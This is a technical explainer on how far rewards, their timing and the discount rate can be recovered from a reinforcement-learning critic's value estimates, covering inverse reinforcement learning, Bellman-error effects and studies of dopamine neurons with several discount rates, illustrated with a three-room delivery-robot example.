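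| Entropy-regularised behaviour | Any that keep the expected reward of each action, and potential shaping |
| Optimal behaviour | All those for entropy-regularised behaviour, and changes in how much worse the inferior actions are |

State values and entropy-regularised behaviour each distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Shaping changes the values but not the behaviour, while moving reward between the two doors changes the behaviour but can leave the values of a fixed policy unchanged. Neither source therefore ranks above the other in the ordering. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone.

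Two rewards that produce the same entropy-regularised behaviour can differ only by potential shaping and by changes that preserve the expected reward of each action. If they also give the same state values, the shaping potential Φ must be zero, so only the second kind of difference remains. Behaviour and state values together are therefore exactly as informative about the reward as a full table of action values. For a strictly optimal agent, they are less informative because the penalties on unused actions can still vary.

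Randomness in the agent's choices thus helps the observer, and Skalse and colleagues find the same effect in people's judgements. A common way to learn rewards is to show people pairs of short behaviours and ask which is better. If people always chose correctly, their answers would give only a ranking. But if they make more mistakes when the two behaviours are closer in worth, and their error rate follows a known formula, the observer can calculate the size of the difference from that rate. With unlimited data, these noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible move.

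### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues apply the same ordering to the uses of a reward. An ambiguity is harmless for some purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result. The ambiguity of behaviour is therefore harmless to an engineer who wants to train a new robot for the same building, because any reward that explains the old robot's entropy-regularised behaviour has the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and colleagues also prove that this guarantee can fail in a different building.

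A critic's state values are not enough even to tell an engineer which door a new robot should use. The storeroom's value of 9 is compatible with a reward of 5 for the left door and −5 for the right, or the reverse. Shaping can move reward from the dock to the steps that lead there without changing any of the robot's choices. This is harmless to the engineer, but it makes it impossible to separate means from ends through behaviour alone.

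*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Skalse and Abate, covers the case where the observer has the wrong model of the agent. It reports that a wrong guess about λ changes the inferred rewards but is harmless if the observer only wants to rank policies, because the ranking stays correct. In the robot's case, with the values held at 8.1, 9 and 10, doubling λ changes the inferred reward for going from the hallway to the storeroom from −1.39 to −2.77.

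Mistakes about the discount rate or the environment are more serious. The same work proves that even a small error in either can make the inferred reward so wrong that it no longer has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

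## Does knowing the environment and the policy settle the matter?

Someone who knows a critic's exact values, the dynamics, the policy and the discount rate can calculate which states each value comes from. They first recover the average reward in each state, then work out how often the agent will reach that state and how much discounting shrinks the reward by the time it does.

### Tracing a value to its source states

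The delivery robot always goes from the hallway (A) to the storeroom (B) to the dock (C). With γ = 0.9, these states have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Rearranging the Bellman equation to r_π = V − γP_πV gives the only policy-averaged reward that fits these values: r(A) = 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, r(B) = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and r(C) = 10.

For the second step, we substitute the Bellman equation into its own right-hand side again and again:

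V = r_π + γP_π r_π + γ²P_π² r_π + … = M r_π, where M = I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …

Multiplying M by I − γP_π cancels every term except I, so M = (I − γP_π)^(-1), the closed form that appears in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each entry M(s,s') is the expected discounted number of visits to s' when starting from s. The value of s is therefore the sum of M(s,s')r_π(s') over all states s'.

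| Start | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B | Discounted visits to C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

The hallway's whole value of 8.1 comes from the dock. If the discount rate were 0.5, the same three values would imply rewards of 3.6, 4 and 10, and the hallway's row of M would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The hallway itself would then contribute 3.6 of its value, the storeroom 2 and the dock 2.5.

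A state counts again each time the agent returns to it. If the robot stays at the dock forever and collects a reward of 1 per step, M(C,C) is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the dock's value is 10 × 1 = 10.

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, trace this matrix to work by Dayan in 1993 and to the older "fundamental matrix" of probability theory. They point out that M(s,s') is the value s would have if s' gave a reward of 1 and every other state gave nothing. A program can therefore learn M by TD without seeing any rewards, and then multiply it by any reward function to get the values.

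M also predicts how the values change if the engineers remove a reward. Removing the dock's reward of 10 lowers each state's value by 10 × M(s,C), so the hallway's value falls from 8.1 to 0. This holds only while the robot keeps its old policy. If it learns to go somewhere else, M changes because the robot's visits change.

Someone who knows the environment but not the policy cannot calculate M, and the values alone may fit several policies. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) therefore proposes keeping a second table during training that counts discounted future visits and is updated by the same rule as the action values. The paper proves that if both tables start at zero, the counts multiplied by the rewards equal the action values after every update.

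A learned table of visit counts can differ from the true M. In one experiment, an agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games. Its learned counts gave too much weight to going bust, compared with simulated play from the same hand, and the agent stopped drawing cards too early. The true M shows which states an accurate critic's values depend on, but a badly trained critic's values may depend on visit rates that will never occur.

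### What an exact calculation still hides

The calculation gives only the average reward over the policy's actions, so it cannot separate the rewards for the storeroom's two doors if the robot uses both. If the robot always uses the left door, the calculation gives the exact reward for that door but not the reward for the right one.

Rewards that depend on where an action leads also can't be recovered, even from the action values. This matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action in the hallway leads to the storeroom or the dock with equal chances, and its average reward is 0. The true rewards could be 50 for arriving in the storeroom and −50 for arriving at the dock, or the reverse. If a repair to the floor raises the chance of reaching the storeroom to 60 per cent, the action's average reward becomes 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 in the first case and −10 in the second.

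Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, even slightly, an action's average reward could be any number. They add that the result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If we know that rewards depend only on the state and action, having the action values removes the problem.

Reward channels also stay hidden, unless the critic has a separate output for each.

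Some of this information is lost when a program keeps only the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), as actor-critic programs often do. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that advantages stay the same under any change to the reward that leaves action values the same, and also under potential shaping. An engineer who saved only the advantages could not tell whether the dock's reward arrives at the dock or on the steps towards it.

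### Small errors in value, large errors in reward

Real critics are never exact. If the critic's estimate for state s is off by e(s), the reward we calculate from it is off by

e(s) − γE[e(s')],

where the average is over the next state. If no estimate is off by more than ε, no calculated reward is off by more than (1 + γ)ε. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derive this relation and show that the error can be this large when two states lead to each other and their errors have opposite signs.

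Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms forever, collecting a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. Both rooms have a value of 100. If the critic is off by 1 per cent and gives 101 for one room and 99 for the other, the calculated rewards are

101 − 0.99 × 99 = 2.99 and 99 − 0.99 × 101 = −0.99.

The second room now seems to carry a penalty almost as large as its true reward. But if the critic gives both rooms a value of 101, the calculated reward is 1.01 in each, which is nearly correct. The error in the calculated reward therefore comes mainly from differences between neighbouring states' errors, since the errors they share mostly cancel.

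The error in the calculated reward is the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Fujimoto and colleagues measured it for neural-network critics of five simulated walking and running bodies. Their simulator was deterministic, so they could find the true values by running the policy from each state. The next table covers critics trained by fitted Q-evaluation, a relative of TD, on a million steps of the policy's own behaviour. The average reward is the average true value multiplied by 1 − γ, and the typical error is the square root of the mean squared Bellman error.

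| Simulated body | Average reward per step | Average error in value | Typical error in calculated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.9 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Walker2d | 5.3 | under 1% | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.8 | 3% | 6.2 |
| Ant | 5.8 | 11% | 6.2 |
| Humanoid | 5.7 | 2% | 6.8 |

For the first two bodies, the rewards calculated from the critic would be accurate enough to use. For the humanoid, the values are only 2 per cent off, but the typical error in the calculated reward is larger than the average reward. A few steps with very large errors may account for much of this, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

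A critic with less accurate values can give more accurate rewards. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained critics by Bellman residual minimisation, which directly reduces the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. For the humanoid, the error in value rose to 6 per cent, but the typical error in the calculated reward fell to about 1.1.

Total reward over a long stretch is much easier to recover than the reward of a single step. When we add up the discounted calculated rewards along a fixed path of k steps, the values in between cancel and leave V(s₀) − γ^k V(s_k). The error is at most (1 + γ^k)ε, so it doesn't build up as steps are added. In the two-room example, the true discounted reward over 100 steps is 63.4, and the critic's 1 per cent error can shift our result by at most 1.4. Such a critic can show which part of a long route the reward comes from, but not which step. *Q\*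 Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) proves a related result for whole policies, in which Bellman errors of opposite sign also cancel.

If we know the dynamics only from recorded runs, random variation in those runs adds noise to the calculated rewards. When the robot goes from the hallway to the storeroom or the dock half the time each, the exact hallway value is 8.55. A run through the storeroom gives a calculated reward of 8.55 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.45, and a run straight to the dock gives −0.45. Over many runs these average to the correct 0, but their squares average about 0.2, so a test that squares the gap on each run would show an error even for a perfect critic. The standard remedy is to draw two independent next states after the same action, which Xie and Jiang call unrealistic outside a simulator.

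### Critics that cannot represent the true values

The calculation also assumes that the critic can represent the true values. A table with one entry per state can, but a program with millions of states usually has to describe each state by a limited number of features. The simplest such critic is linear, meaning it multiplies each of k features by a learned weight and adds the results. If Φ is a matrix with one row per state and one column per feature, and w is the vector of weights, the critic's values are Φw.

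TD learning changes each weight in proportion to the TD error and the corresponding feature. The weights settle when these changes average to zero:

Φ'D(r_π + γP_πΦw − Φw) = 0.

Here Φ' is the transpose of Φ, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each state's share of the training updates. Rearranging gives

Φ'D(Φ − γP_πΦ)w = Φ'Dr_π.

The rewards appear only on the right-hand side, in the k numbers Φ'Dr_π. Two reward functions that give the same k numbers produce the same critic. With 1,000 states and 50 independent features, 950 of the 1,000 average rewards remain free, even if we know everything else about the training.

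Suppose the robot's critic has two features, one that marks the hallway and storeroom together and one that marks the dock. The critic must give the hallway and the storeroom the same value, w₁, and it gives the dock w₂. If the robot always follows the chain and training updates all three states equally often, the equation becomes

1.1w₁ − 0.9w₂ = r(A) + r(B) and w₂ = r(C).

With rewards of 0, 0 and 10, the critic's values are 8.18, 8.18 and 10. Rewards of 3, −3 and 10 give the same values, because only the sum of the first two rewards affects them. But the true value of the storeroom is 9 in the first case and 6 in the second.

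If we ignore the features and invert these values as if they were exact, we get a reward of 0.82 in the hallway and a penalty of 0.82 in the storeroom. Neither exists if the actual rewards were 0, 0 and 10. Someone who knew the features could work out that the dock gives 10 and that the other two rewards add up to 0.

That person would also need to know the training data. If training updated the storeroom twice as often as the hallway, the shared value would be 8.57 instead of 8.18, even though the rewards and the policy were the same.

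Blier and colleagues note that linear TD does not generally converge to the weights that give the most accurate values the features allow. The mismatch can be worse when the data come from a different policy. Fujimoto and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Kolter that the Bellman error can then be arbitrarily large, which would make the calculated rewards arbitrarily wrong. Large neural networks are less restricted. Those in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments could closely satisfy the Bellman equation on their data, so a shortage of features does not explain the errors in the table.

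### Values that come from missing data

The Bellman equation determines a single value function only if it holds in every state the agent can reach, but training checks it only on recorded transitions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data omit even one state-action pair that the policy would reach from a recorded pair, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the equation exactly on all the data.

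Their example has two states, which we can call the storeroom and the dock, and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The data contain a single transition, from the storeroom to the dock. With γ = 0.9, a critic that values the storeroom at 9 and the dock at 10 satisfies the equation on that transition, because 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. The original storeroom and dock had the same values, but here no reward produced them. The data contain no transition out of the dock that could contradict its value of 10, and the storeroom's 9 follows from that value.

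The opposite can happen too. Suppose the critic correctly values the storeroom at 0 but values the unrecorded dock at −10. The calculated reward in the storeroom is then 0 − 0.9 × (−10) = 9, although the storeroom gives no reward.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate one policy from data collected by a noisier version of it. At the highest noise level, the noisy version chose half its actions at random, so the data rarely showed what the original policy would have done next. For the humanoid, a critic trained by Bellman residual minimisation had a typical Bellman error of only about 0.3. The rewards calculated from its values therefore nearly matched the true ones on the recorded steps, but the values themselves were off by 63 per cent on average. Fitted Q-evaluation had a much larger typical Bellman error, about 22, yet its values were only 10 per cent off.

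So a close match between the calculated and recorded rewards shows only that each value is consistent with its neighbours, not that the values came from those rewards. Their overall level may depend on the network's estimates for unrecorded actions.

### The reward the critic learned from

Even a perfect calculation recovers only the reward used to train the critic, which often differs from the original because engineers change it. They may cap large rewards, divide all rewards by a constant to keep the numbers manageable, or subtract a small penalty at each step to encourage speed. The next table shows how each change affects the three-room chain at γ = 0.9, when the dock's original reward is 10.

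| Change before training | Values of A, B, C | Rewards the calculation recovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1, 9, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Cap every reward at 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Divide every reward by 5 | 1.62, 1.8, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Subtract 1 at every step | 5.39, 7.1, 9 | −1, −1, 9 |

We can undo the division or the penalty if we know about it, but we can't undo the cap, because a dock reward of 1, 10 or 1,000 would have produced the same critic. If the program keeps adjusting the divisor during training, we also need to know which divisor the final critic reflects.

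Bonuses for unpredictable behaviour can also look like rewards. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose an exit from the hallway and, with λ = 1, earns an entropy bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69. A critic that includes such bonuses values the hallway at 9.24 instead of 8.55, so the calculation gives a reward of 0.69 for being there. That 0.69 comes from the coin toss, not from a reward the engineers set, and it would disappear if the robot always chose the same exit.

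The way a training program handles the end of a run can also mislead an observer. Fujimoto and colleagues stop their simulations after 1,000 steps but, as is common, train their critics as if the rewards would continue. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state at the cut-off still has a value of 100. An observer who assumed that nothing follows the last step would calculate a reward of 100 there instead of 1.

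### How recent methods pick one reward

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 recover rewards by estimating values and inverting the Bellman equation. They start from behaviour instead of a trained critic, so they need an assumption, called a normalisation, to supply the missing number for each state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states its normalisation openly. The user picks a reference policy μ and fixes the average reward that μ would earn in each state at a chosen number g(s). A common choice in economics is to say that doing nothing earns 0. The method first estimates how often the agent takes each action. It then treats log π(a|s) − g(s) as if it were a reward and calculates the action values Q of the reference policy under it. The recovered reward is

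r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s),

where the sum is over the actions b in state s.

In the example with λ = 1, the robot goes from the hallway to the storeroom a quarter of the time and to the dock three-quarters of the time. It has only one action in the storeroom and at the dock, so fixing the average reward there fixes the reward. If we set g to 0 everywhere and use the move to the storeroom as the reference action, the method gives a reward of 1.10 for moving to the dock and 0 for everything else. If the true reward at the dock is 10, setting g to 0 has already ruled it out. If we instead enter the correct reference rewards, which are −1.39 for the move to the storeroom, 0 in the storeroom and 10 at the dock, the method gives the correct reward of −1.19 for the direct move to the dock.

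The same work shows that known values can replace the assumed rewards. If the reference policy has known values h, the right choice is g = h − γP_μh, where P_μ is the dynamics averaged over that policy's actions. This is the calculation at the start of this section, with h in place of V. A good critic of the robot's own policy can therefore supply the normalisation. The method still requires λ, because without it we know the average reward in each state but not how much rewards differ between actions.

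Measured rewards can also supply the normalisation. In a simulated test with 20 actions, the researchers combined 2,500 runs that showed behaviour with others that showed states and rewards but no actions. With 5,000 of these extra runs, the mean squared error of the recovered rewards was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the method relied on an action whose reward really was 0. With 100 extra runs, the two approaches were about equally accurate. The simulation guaranteed that the normalisation was true, so these tests show that the method works under that condition.

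Other methods choose the missing numbers less directly. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn how small changes to an action affect how likely an expert is to take it. This determines the action values in each state except for an unknown constant, which can differ between states. They choose the constants by setting the value of final, inescapable states to 0 and otherwise preferring small rewards. They then calculate each reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s'), clip and rescale the results, and train a reward network on them.

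Across six maze and robot-manipulation tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, and performance fell when Chen and colleagues left the constants out. The preference for small rewards evidently suited these tasks. It would be misleading for the delivery robot, because rewards close to zero explain the robot's choices as well as a reward of 10 at the dock does. Correlation is also unaffected by the overall scale of the rewards and by any constant added to all of them.

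*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing data by pooling the behaviour of many agents in one environment. An agent need not visit every state if others do and if a few shared patterns describe everyone's choices. However, the method assumes the same normalisation for all agents. In one of the paper's examples, a city's commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding. If we set the reward for waiting to 0 for everyone, but some commuters hate waiting, we will misjudge their other rewards too.

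These methods also take the discount rate as given because, as van der Laan and colleagues note, observed choices do not determine it without further assumptions or information.

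## Can values at several discount rates separate the size of a reward from its delay?

A single value does not separate the size of a reward from its delay, even if we know the discount rate. At γ = 0.9, the hallway's value of 8.1 could come from a reward of 10 two steps away, 9 one step away or 23.2 ten steps away. Delaying a reward by one step leaves the value unchanged if the reward also grows by a factor of 1/γ. Tano, Dayan and Pouget, in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this also leaves the whole probability distribution of the discounted total unchanged. A critic that learned that distribution, instead of only its average, therefore could not separate size from delay either.

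A single value can also hide a mixture of good and bad outcomes. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a very hot cup of coffee, which burns the mouth now but will be delicious in a few minutes. Someone who knew only the total value might buy the coffee even if they had no time to let it cool.

### Discounting or a chance of breaking down

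Values alone also can't separate discounting from the chance that the run ends. Suppose the run ends with probability h after each step. A reward t steps away then arrives with probability (1 − h)^t, so it adds its size times (γ(1 − h))^t to the value. Only the product γ(1 − h) affects the value. A robot with γ = 0.9 that never breaks down has the same values as a robot that doesn't discount but has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down after each step.

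Perfect maintenance would raise the second robot's hallway value from 8.1 to 10, but it would not help the first robot, which has no fault to repair.

*Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024) describes the same equivalence for a squirrel that buries an acorn. The squirrel may forget where the acorn is, a competitor may find it, or a fungus may infect it. If this risk is constant and known, the acorn's value should fall by the same fraction for every unit of delay, as it does with a fixed γ.

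An unknown risk changes the shape of the curve. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent per step, the acorn has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one step and a 55 per cent chance of surviving ten. With a steady risk of 10 per cent per step, the chance of surviving ten steps is 35 per cent. Uncertainty about risk may therefore help explain why people and animals often discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting.

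### Can we work out an unknown discount rate?

Economists have the same difficulty when they study people's choices over time. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result that, for any discount factor below 1, some set of utilities (the equivalent of rewards) explains the observed choices perfectly. Many researchers therefore assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

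Other studies use an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some fact changes what people expect to get later but not what they get now. For example, a textbook's resale price doesn't affect how useful the book is this term. If students respond strongly to the resale price, they must care about the future.

For a critic, one fact of this kind can be enough. Suppose we know that the robot goes from the hallway (A) to the storeroom (B) to the dock (C), and that the first two rooms give the same immediate reward, although we don't know how large it is. Subtracting one room's Bellman equation from the other's removes that reward:

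V(A) − V(B) = γ(V(B) − V(C)), or 8.1 − 9 = γ(9 − 10).

So γ is 0.9. If the robot can also break down and we don't know it, the same calculation gives γ(1 − h).

Economists have a harder task because they observe choices instead of values, and the values behind those choices depend on the unknown discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that, if we set aside discount factors near 1, an exclusion restriction on utilities narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one candidate.

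*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which two discount rates produce the same value. An agent reaches a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on successive steps. The branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 8 at both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. At the lower rate, discounting shrinks the reward of 50, and at the higher rate, the later penalty cancels most of it. Even someone who knew every reward and the exact value could not tell which rate produced that value.

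Magnac and Thesmar found a condition that leaves only one discount factor. It requires two situations to match in a quantity that combines present utility with expected future utility. Abbring and Daljord consider this hard to check in practice. They add that applied studies often cite the result to support the simpler restriction, which it doesn't cover.

A model of people who put extra weight on the present needs two discount factors, one for the gap between now and later and one for each further period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that economists need at least two exclusion restrictions in this case.

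### Recovering the timeline of rewards

Engineers normally know the discount rates they set, and they can give a critic several outputs, each with a different rate. Let m₀ be the expected reward now, m₁ the expected reward one step from now, and so on. The output for rate γ is then

V_γ(s) = m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …

Tano and colleagues observe that this is a standard invertible transform of the reward timeline, called the z-transform. If we knew V_γ(s) exactly at every rate, we could recover every m. At γ = 0 the value is m₀. Subtracting m₀ from V_γ(s) and dividing by γ leaves m₁ + γm₂ + …, which approaches m₁ as γ goes to 0. Repeating these steps gives m₂ and the rest.

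If we know that only one reward is coming, values at two discount rates are enough to separate its size from its delay. The table shows four rewards that all give the hallway a value of 8.1 at γ = 0.9.

| Size of reward | Steps away | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| 11.1 | 3 | 8.1 | 1.4 |

Suppose the second output is 2.5. The ratio of the two values is 8.1/2.5 = 3.24, and each step of delay multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Since 1.8² = 3.24, the reward is two steps away. Its size is 8.1/0.9² = 10.

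When there is more than one reward, values at two discount rates can be misleading. The right branch of the fork is worth 8 at both 0.2 and 0.8, which looks like an immediate reward of 8. A third output, at 0.5, would be 12.5 and rule that out. In general, if no reward arrives after step T, we need T + 1 different rates to recover every expected reward from now to step T.

The timeline contains only expected rewards, so it doesn't separate the size of a reward from its probability. An expected reward of 10 two steps away could be a guaranteed 10 or a 50 per cent chance of 20. It could also be a reward of 12.3 for a robot with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down after each step.

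### An output that ignores the future

An output with γ = 0 gives the immediate reward without requiring knowledge of the dynamics. For the hallway, storeroom and dock, it would give 0, 0 and 10. This shows that only the dock is an end in itself, and rules out other explanations of the values 8.1, 9 and 10, such as rewards of 3.6, 4 and 10 with a discount rate of 0.5.

A rate close to zero works almost as well. If every reward is between −10 and 10, an output at γ = 0.01 differs from the immediate reward by at most 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.1. Samiei and colleagues' program keeps ten sets of action values, but its lowest rate is 0.5. At that rate the hallway has a value of 2.5, although its immediate reward is 0.

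At γ = 0, the TD target is the reward received, so a value output trained with that discount is a reward predictor. Someone has to add this output while the rewards are still available, and it can't be extracted later from an ordinary critic's single output.

The method also requires every output to evaluate the same policy. In a second fork from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch gives 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 four steps later. If each output instead learned the best achievable value at its own discount rate, the value would be 10 at γ = 0.4, from the left branch, and 131 at γ = 0.9, from the right branch. If we assumed that both values came from a single reward, we would infer a reward of about 183 a little over three steps away, which is not close to what either branch offers.

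To avoid this problem, each output's target must use the next action from the policy the agent follows, even if another action has a higher value at that output's discount rate. Samiei and colleagues' program does this by using the same policy to update all ten sets of values.

### Small errors and nearby rates

Small errors in the outputs can cause large errors in the timeline. Suppose a critic has outputs for discount rates of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, and we know that no reward arrives after step two. For the hallway, the exact values are 3.6, 8.1 and 9.801, which give the correct rewards of 0, 0 and 10. The next table shows what happens if only the middle output is 1 per cent too high.

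| | Now | One step away | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recovered from exact values | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recovered when the 0.9 output is 8.181 | −1.78 | 4.77 | 7.00 |

The recovered rewards are badly wrong because very different timelines can produce almost the same three values. Distant rewards are especially hard to place. A reward 20 steps away counts for 82 per cent of its size at γ = 0.99, 12 per cent at γ = 0.9, and only 0.004 per cent at γ = 0.6. Even a tiny error in the output at γ = 0.6 would hide that contribution.

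A common remedy is regularisation, which here means penalising large recovered rewards so that small errors cannot change the estimate drastically. This makes the estimate more stable but less sharp, and Tano and colleagues note that it becomes less precise for later times.

An output at γ = 0 estimates the immediate reward directly, so no calculation magnifies its error. If the output is off by 0.1, so is our estimate of that reward.

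### Dopamine neurons with different rates

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal TD errors. Masset and colleagues tested whether different neurons use different discount rates, and whether their combined activity reveals when a reward will arrive.

The first experiment used a simulated maze, a straight track of 15 states with one reward on it. The reward's size, which ranged from 1 to 10, and its position changed between episodes. In each episode, an agent used TD learning to learn the value of the starting cue at discount rates of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small neural network then had to report when the reward would arrive, using only those three values. The researchers slightly varied the learning rate and the number of updates so that the network could not memorise the exact values for each case.

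The agent with three different discount rates could separate a reward's size from its delay. The comparison agent, which had three outputs with the same rate, could not do so reliably. When the rates differ, the ratios between the three values depend on the delay but not on the reward's size, because doubling a reward doubles all three values.

Three rates were enough for a 15-step track because each episode had only two unknowns, the reward's size and its time. When Masset and colleagues put two rewards on the track, five rates gave more accurate results than three. The researchers used a trained network instead of inverting the transform directly, partly because inversion is very sensitive to noise.

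The researchers then analysed recordings from eight mice. Each mouse smelled one of four odours, which signalled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The analysis covered 50 dopamine neurons that met criteria such as a high enough firing rate.

The researchers could use the neurons' responses to the odour in place of values, although a TD error normally differs from a value. No water arrived at the moment of the odour, and the mouse had the same expectation just before every odour, so the error at that moment should equal the discounted value of what comes next, apart from a constant.

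Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour that signalled the shortest delay, while others responded nearly as much to odours that signalled longer delays. On average, a reward one second away was worth 56 per cent as much as an immediate one, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across neurons. Exponential discounting fitted individual neurons better than hyperbolic discounting. The animal as a whole could still discount hyperbolically, because averaging exponential curves with different rates gives a roughly hyperbolic curve, as does uncertainty about the risk of losing the reward.

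To recover the timeline, Masset and colleagues divided 12 seconds into steps of a tenth of a second. They had to estimate 120 unknowns from only 50 neurons, so they used regularisation. They estimated the neurons' discount rates from half the trials and decoded the delays from the other half. The decoded times closely matched the true delays, but the match disappeared when they shuffled which response belonged to which neuron.

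They also compared this method with a model that gave every neuron the average discount rate. A single rate cannot produce a timeline, so this model assumed a known reward size and treated each neuron's response as a separate estimate of the delay. The method with different rates was more accurate for the three longer delays but not for the 0.6-second delay.

The researchers estimated the discount rates from responses to the same four delays they were decoding, so the method already relied on examples of the right answers. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received a reward after 7.35 seconds. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount rates estimated from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. Using the rates from the corridor task, the researchers could still decode the three longer delays in the odour task better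 than with shuffled data.

The results for mice concern only the reward's delay, because Masset and colleagues rescaled the neurons' responses and made each decoded timeline add up to 1, which removes information about the reward's size. They also pooled neurons from several animals for most of the decoding, although decoding worked separately in each of the two mice with enough recorded neurons.

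Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found related differences in rats. They measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, a brain area involved in learning and choice. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral part and slowest in the ventral part. Their computer model suggests that when discounting is so slow that a cue's value includes unrelated rewards from many later trials, the learner takes longer to tell good cues from bad ones.

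### Decoding time and size together

In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) tried to recover both the timing and the size of rewards. Sousa's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Four odours predicted the same amount of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. A fifth predicted water after 3 seconds, in an amount that varied between trials but averaged the same as for the other odours.

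Different discount rates cannot separate the fifth odour from the other three-second odour, because both have the same expected reward at every moment. Sousa and colleagues therefore used a second difference between neurons. Some react more strongly when a reward is larger than expected, and others when it is smaller.

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 8. An ordinary TD learner's estimate settles around the average, 5. A learner that makes updates three times as large for good surprises as for bad ones settles around 6.5, and one with the opposite bias settles around 3.5. If the reward is always 5, all three learners settle at 5. The spread of their estimates therefore shows how much the reward varies.

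The researchers recorded 43 dopamine neurons in six mice. They estimated each neuron's discount rate and corrected for it, and the remaining differences in response showed which neurons encoded predictions of larger or smaller rewards. From 450 milliseconds of activity after an odour, they decoded a map of likely reward times and sizes that closely matched the true ones.

On trials when the mice began licking earlier, the reward time decoded from their neurons was also earlier. After a run of larger or smaller rewards, the decoded size changed but the decoded time did not. This is good evidence that the neurons carry separate information about size and time.

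The map does not show whether the size of a reward is linked to its timing. The researchers calculated the distributions of size and time separately and multiplied them, which assumes that after a given odour the size of the reward does not depend on when it arrives. Tano and colleagues note a similar limit for rewards at different times. An expected reward of 5 at step two and another of 5 at step four could mean that exactly one of two rewards of 10 will arrive, or that both or neither will.

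The decoding also requires accurate discount rates, and these are hard to measure in neurons. Five of the 43 neurons had estimated discount factors above 1, which would make later rewards worth more than earlier ones. Sousa suggests that the experiment may have tested too few delays to estimate the discount factors properly. The rates can also change. When the researchers stopped using the odour for the longest delay, the neurons began to discount more steeply.

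If we are wrong about a discount rate, we will infer the wrong size and delay for the reward. Suppose we think an output uses γ = 0.5, but it really uses 0.4. For a reward of 10 two steps away, the output will be 1.6, not the 2.5 it would be at γ = 0.5. If we combine that 1.6 with a value of 8.1 at γ = 0.9, we will infer a reward of 10.8 nearly three steps away. An engineer can avoid this mistake by checking the program's settings, but a neuroscientist has to estimate the rates from the neurons' activity.

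### When is not where

Once we have the timeline, we can calculate a state's value at any other discount rate or for a run that stops early. But we generally can't calculate how that value would change if the engineers removed the reward in one particular room.

Suppose the building has two docks, each two steps from the hallway and each with a reward of 10. The hallway's timeline is 0, 0, 10 whichever dock the robot visits, so at any given discount rate its value is the same for both docks. If the engineers removed the first dock's reward, the hallway's value at γ = 0.9 would fall to 0 for a robot that goes to the first dock and stay at 8.1 for one that goes to the second.

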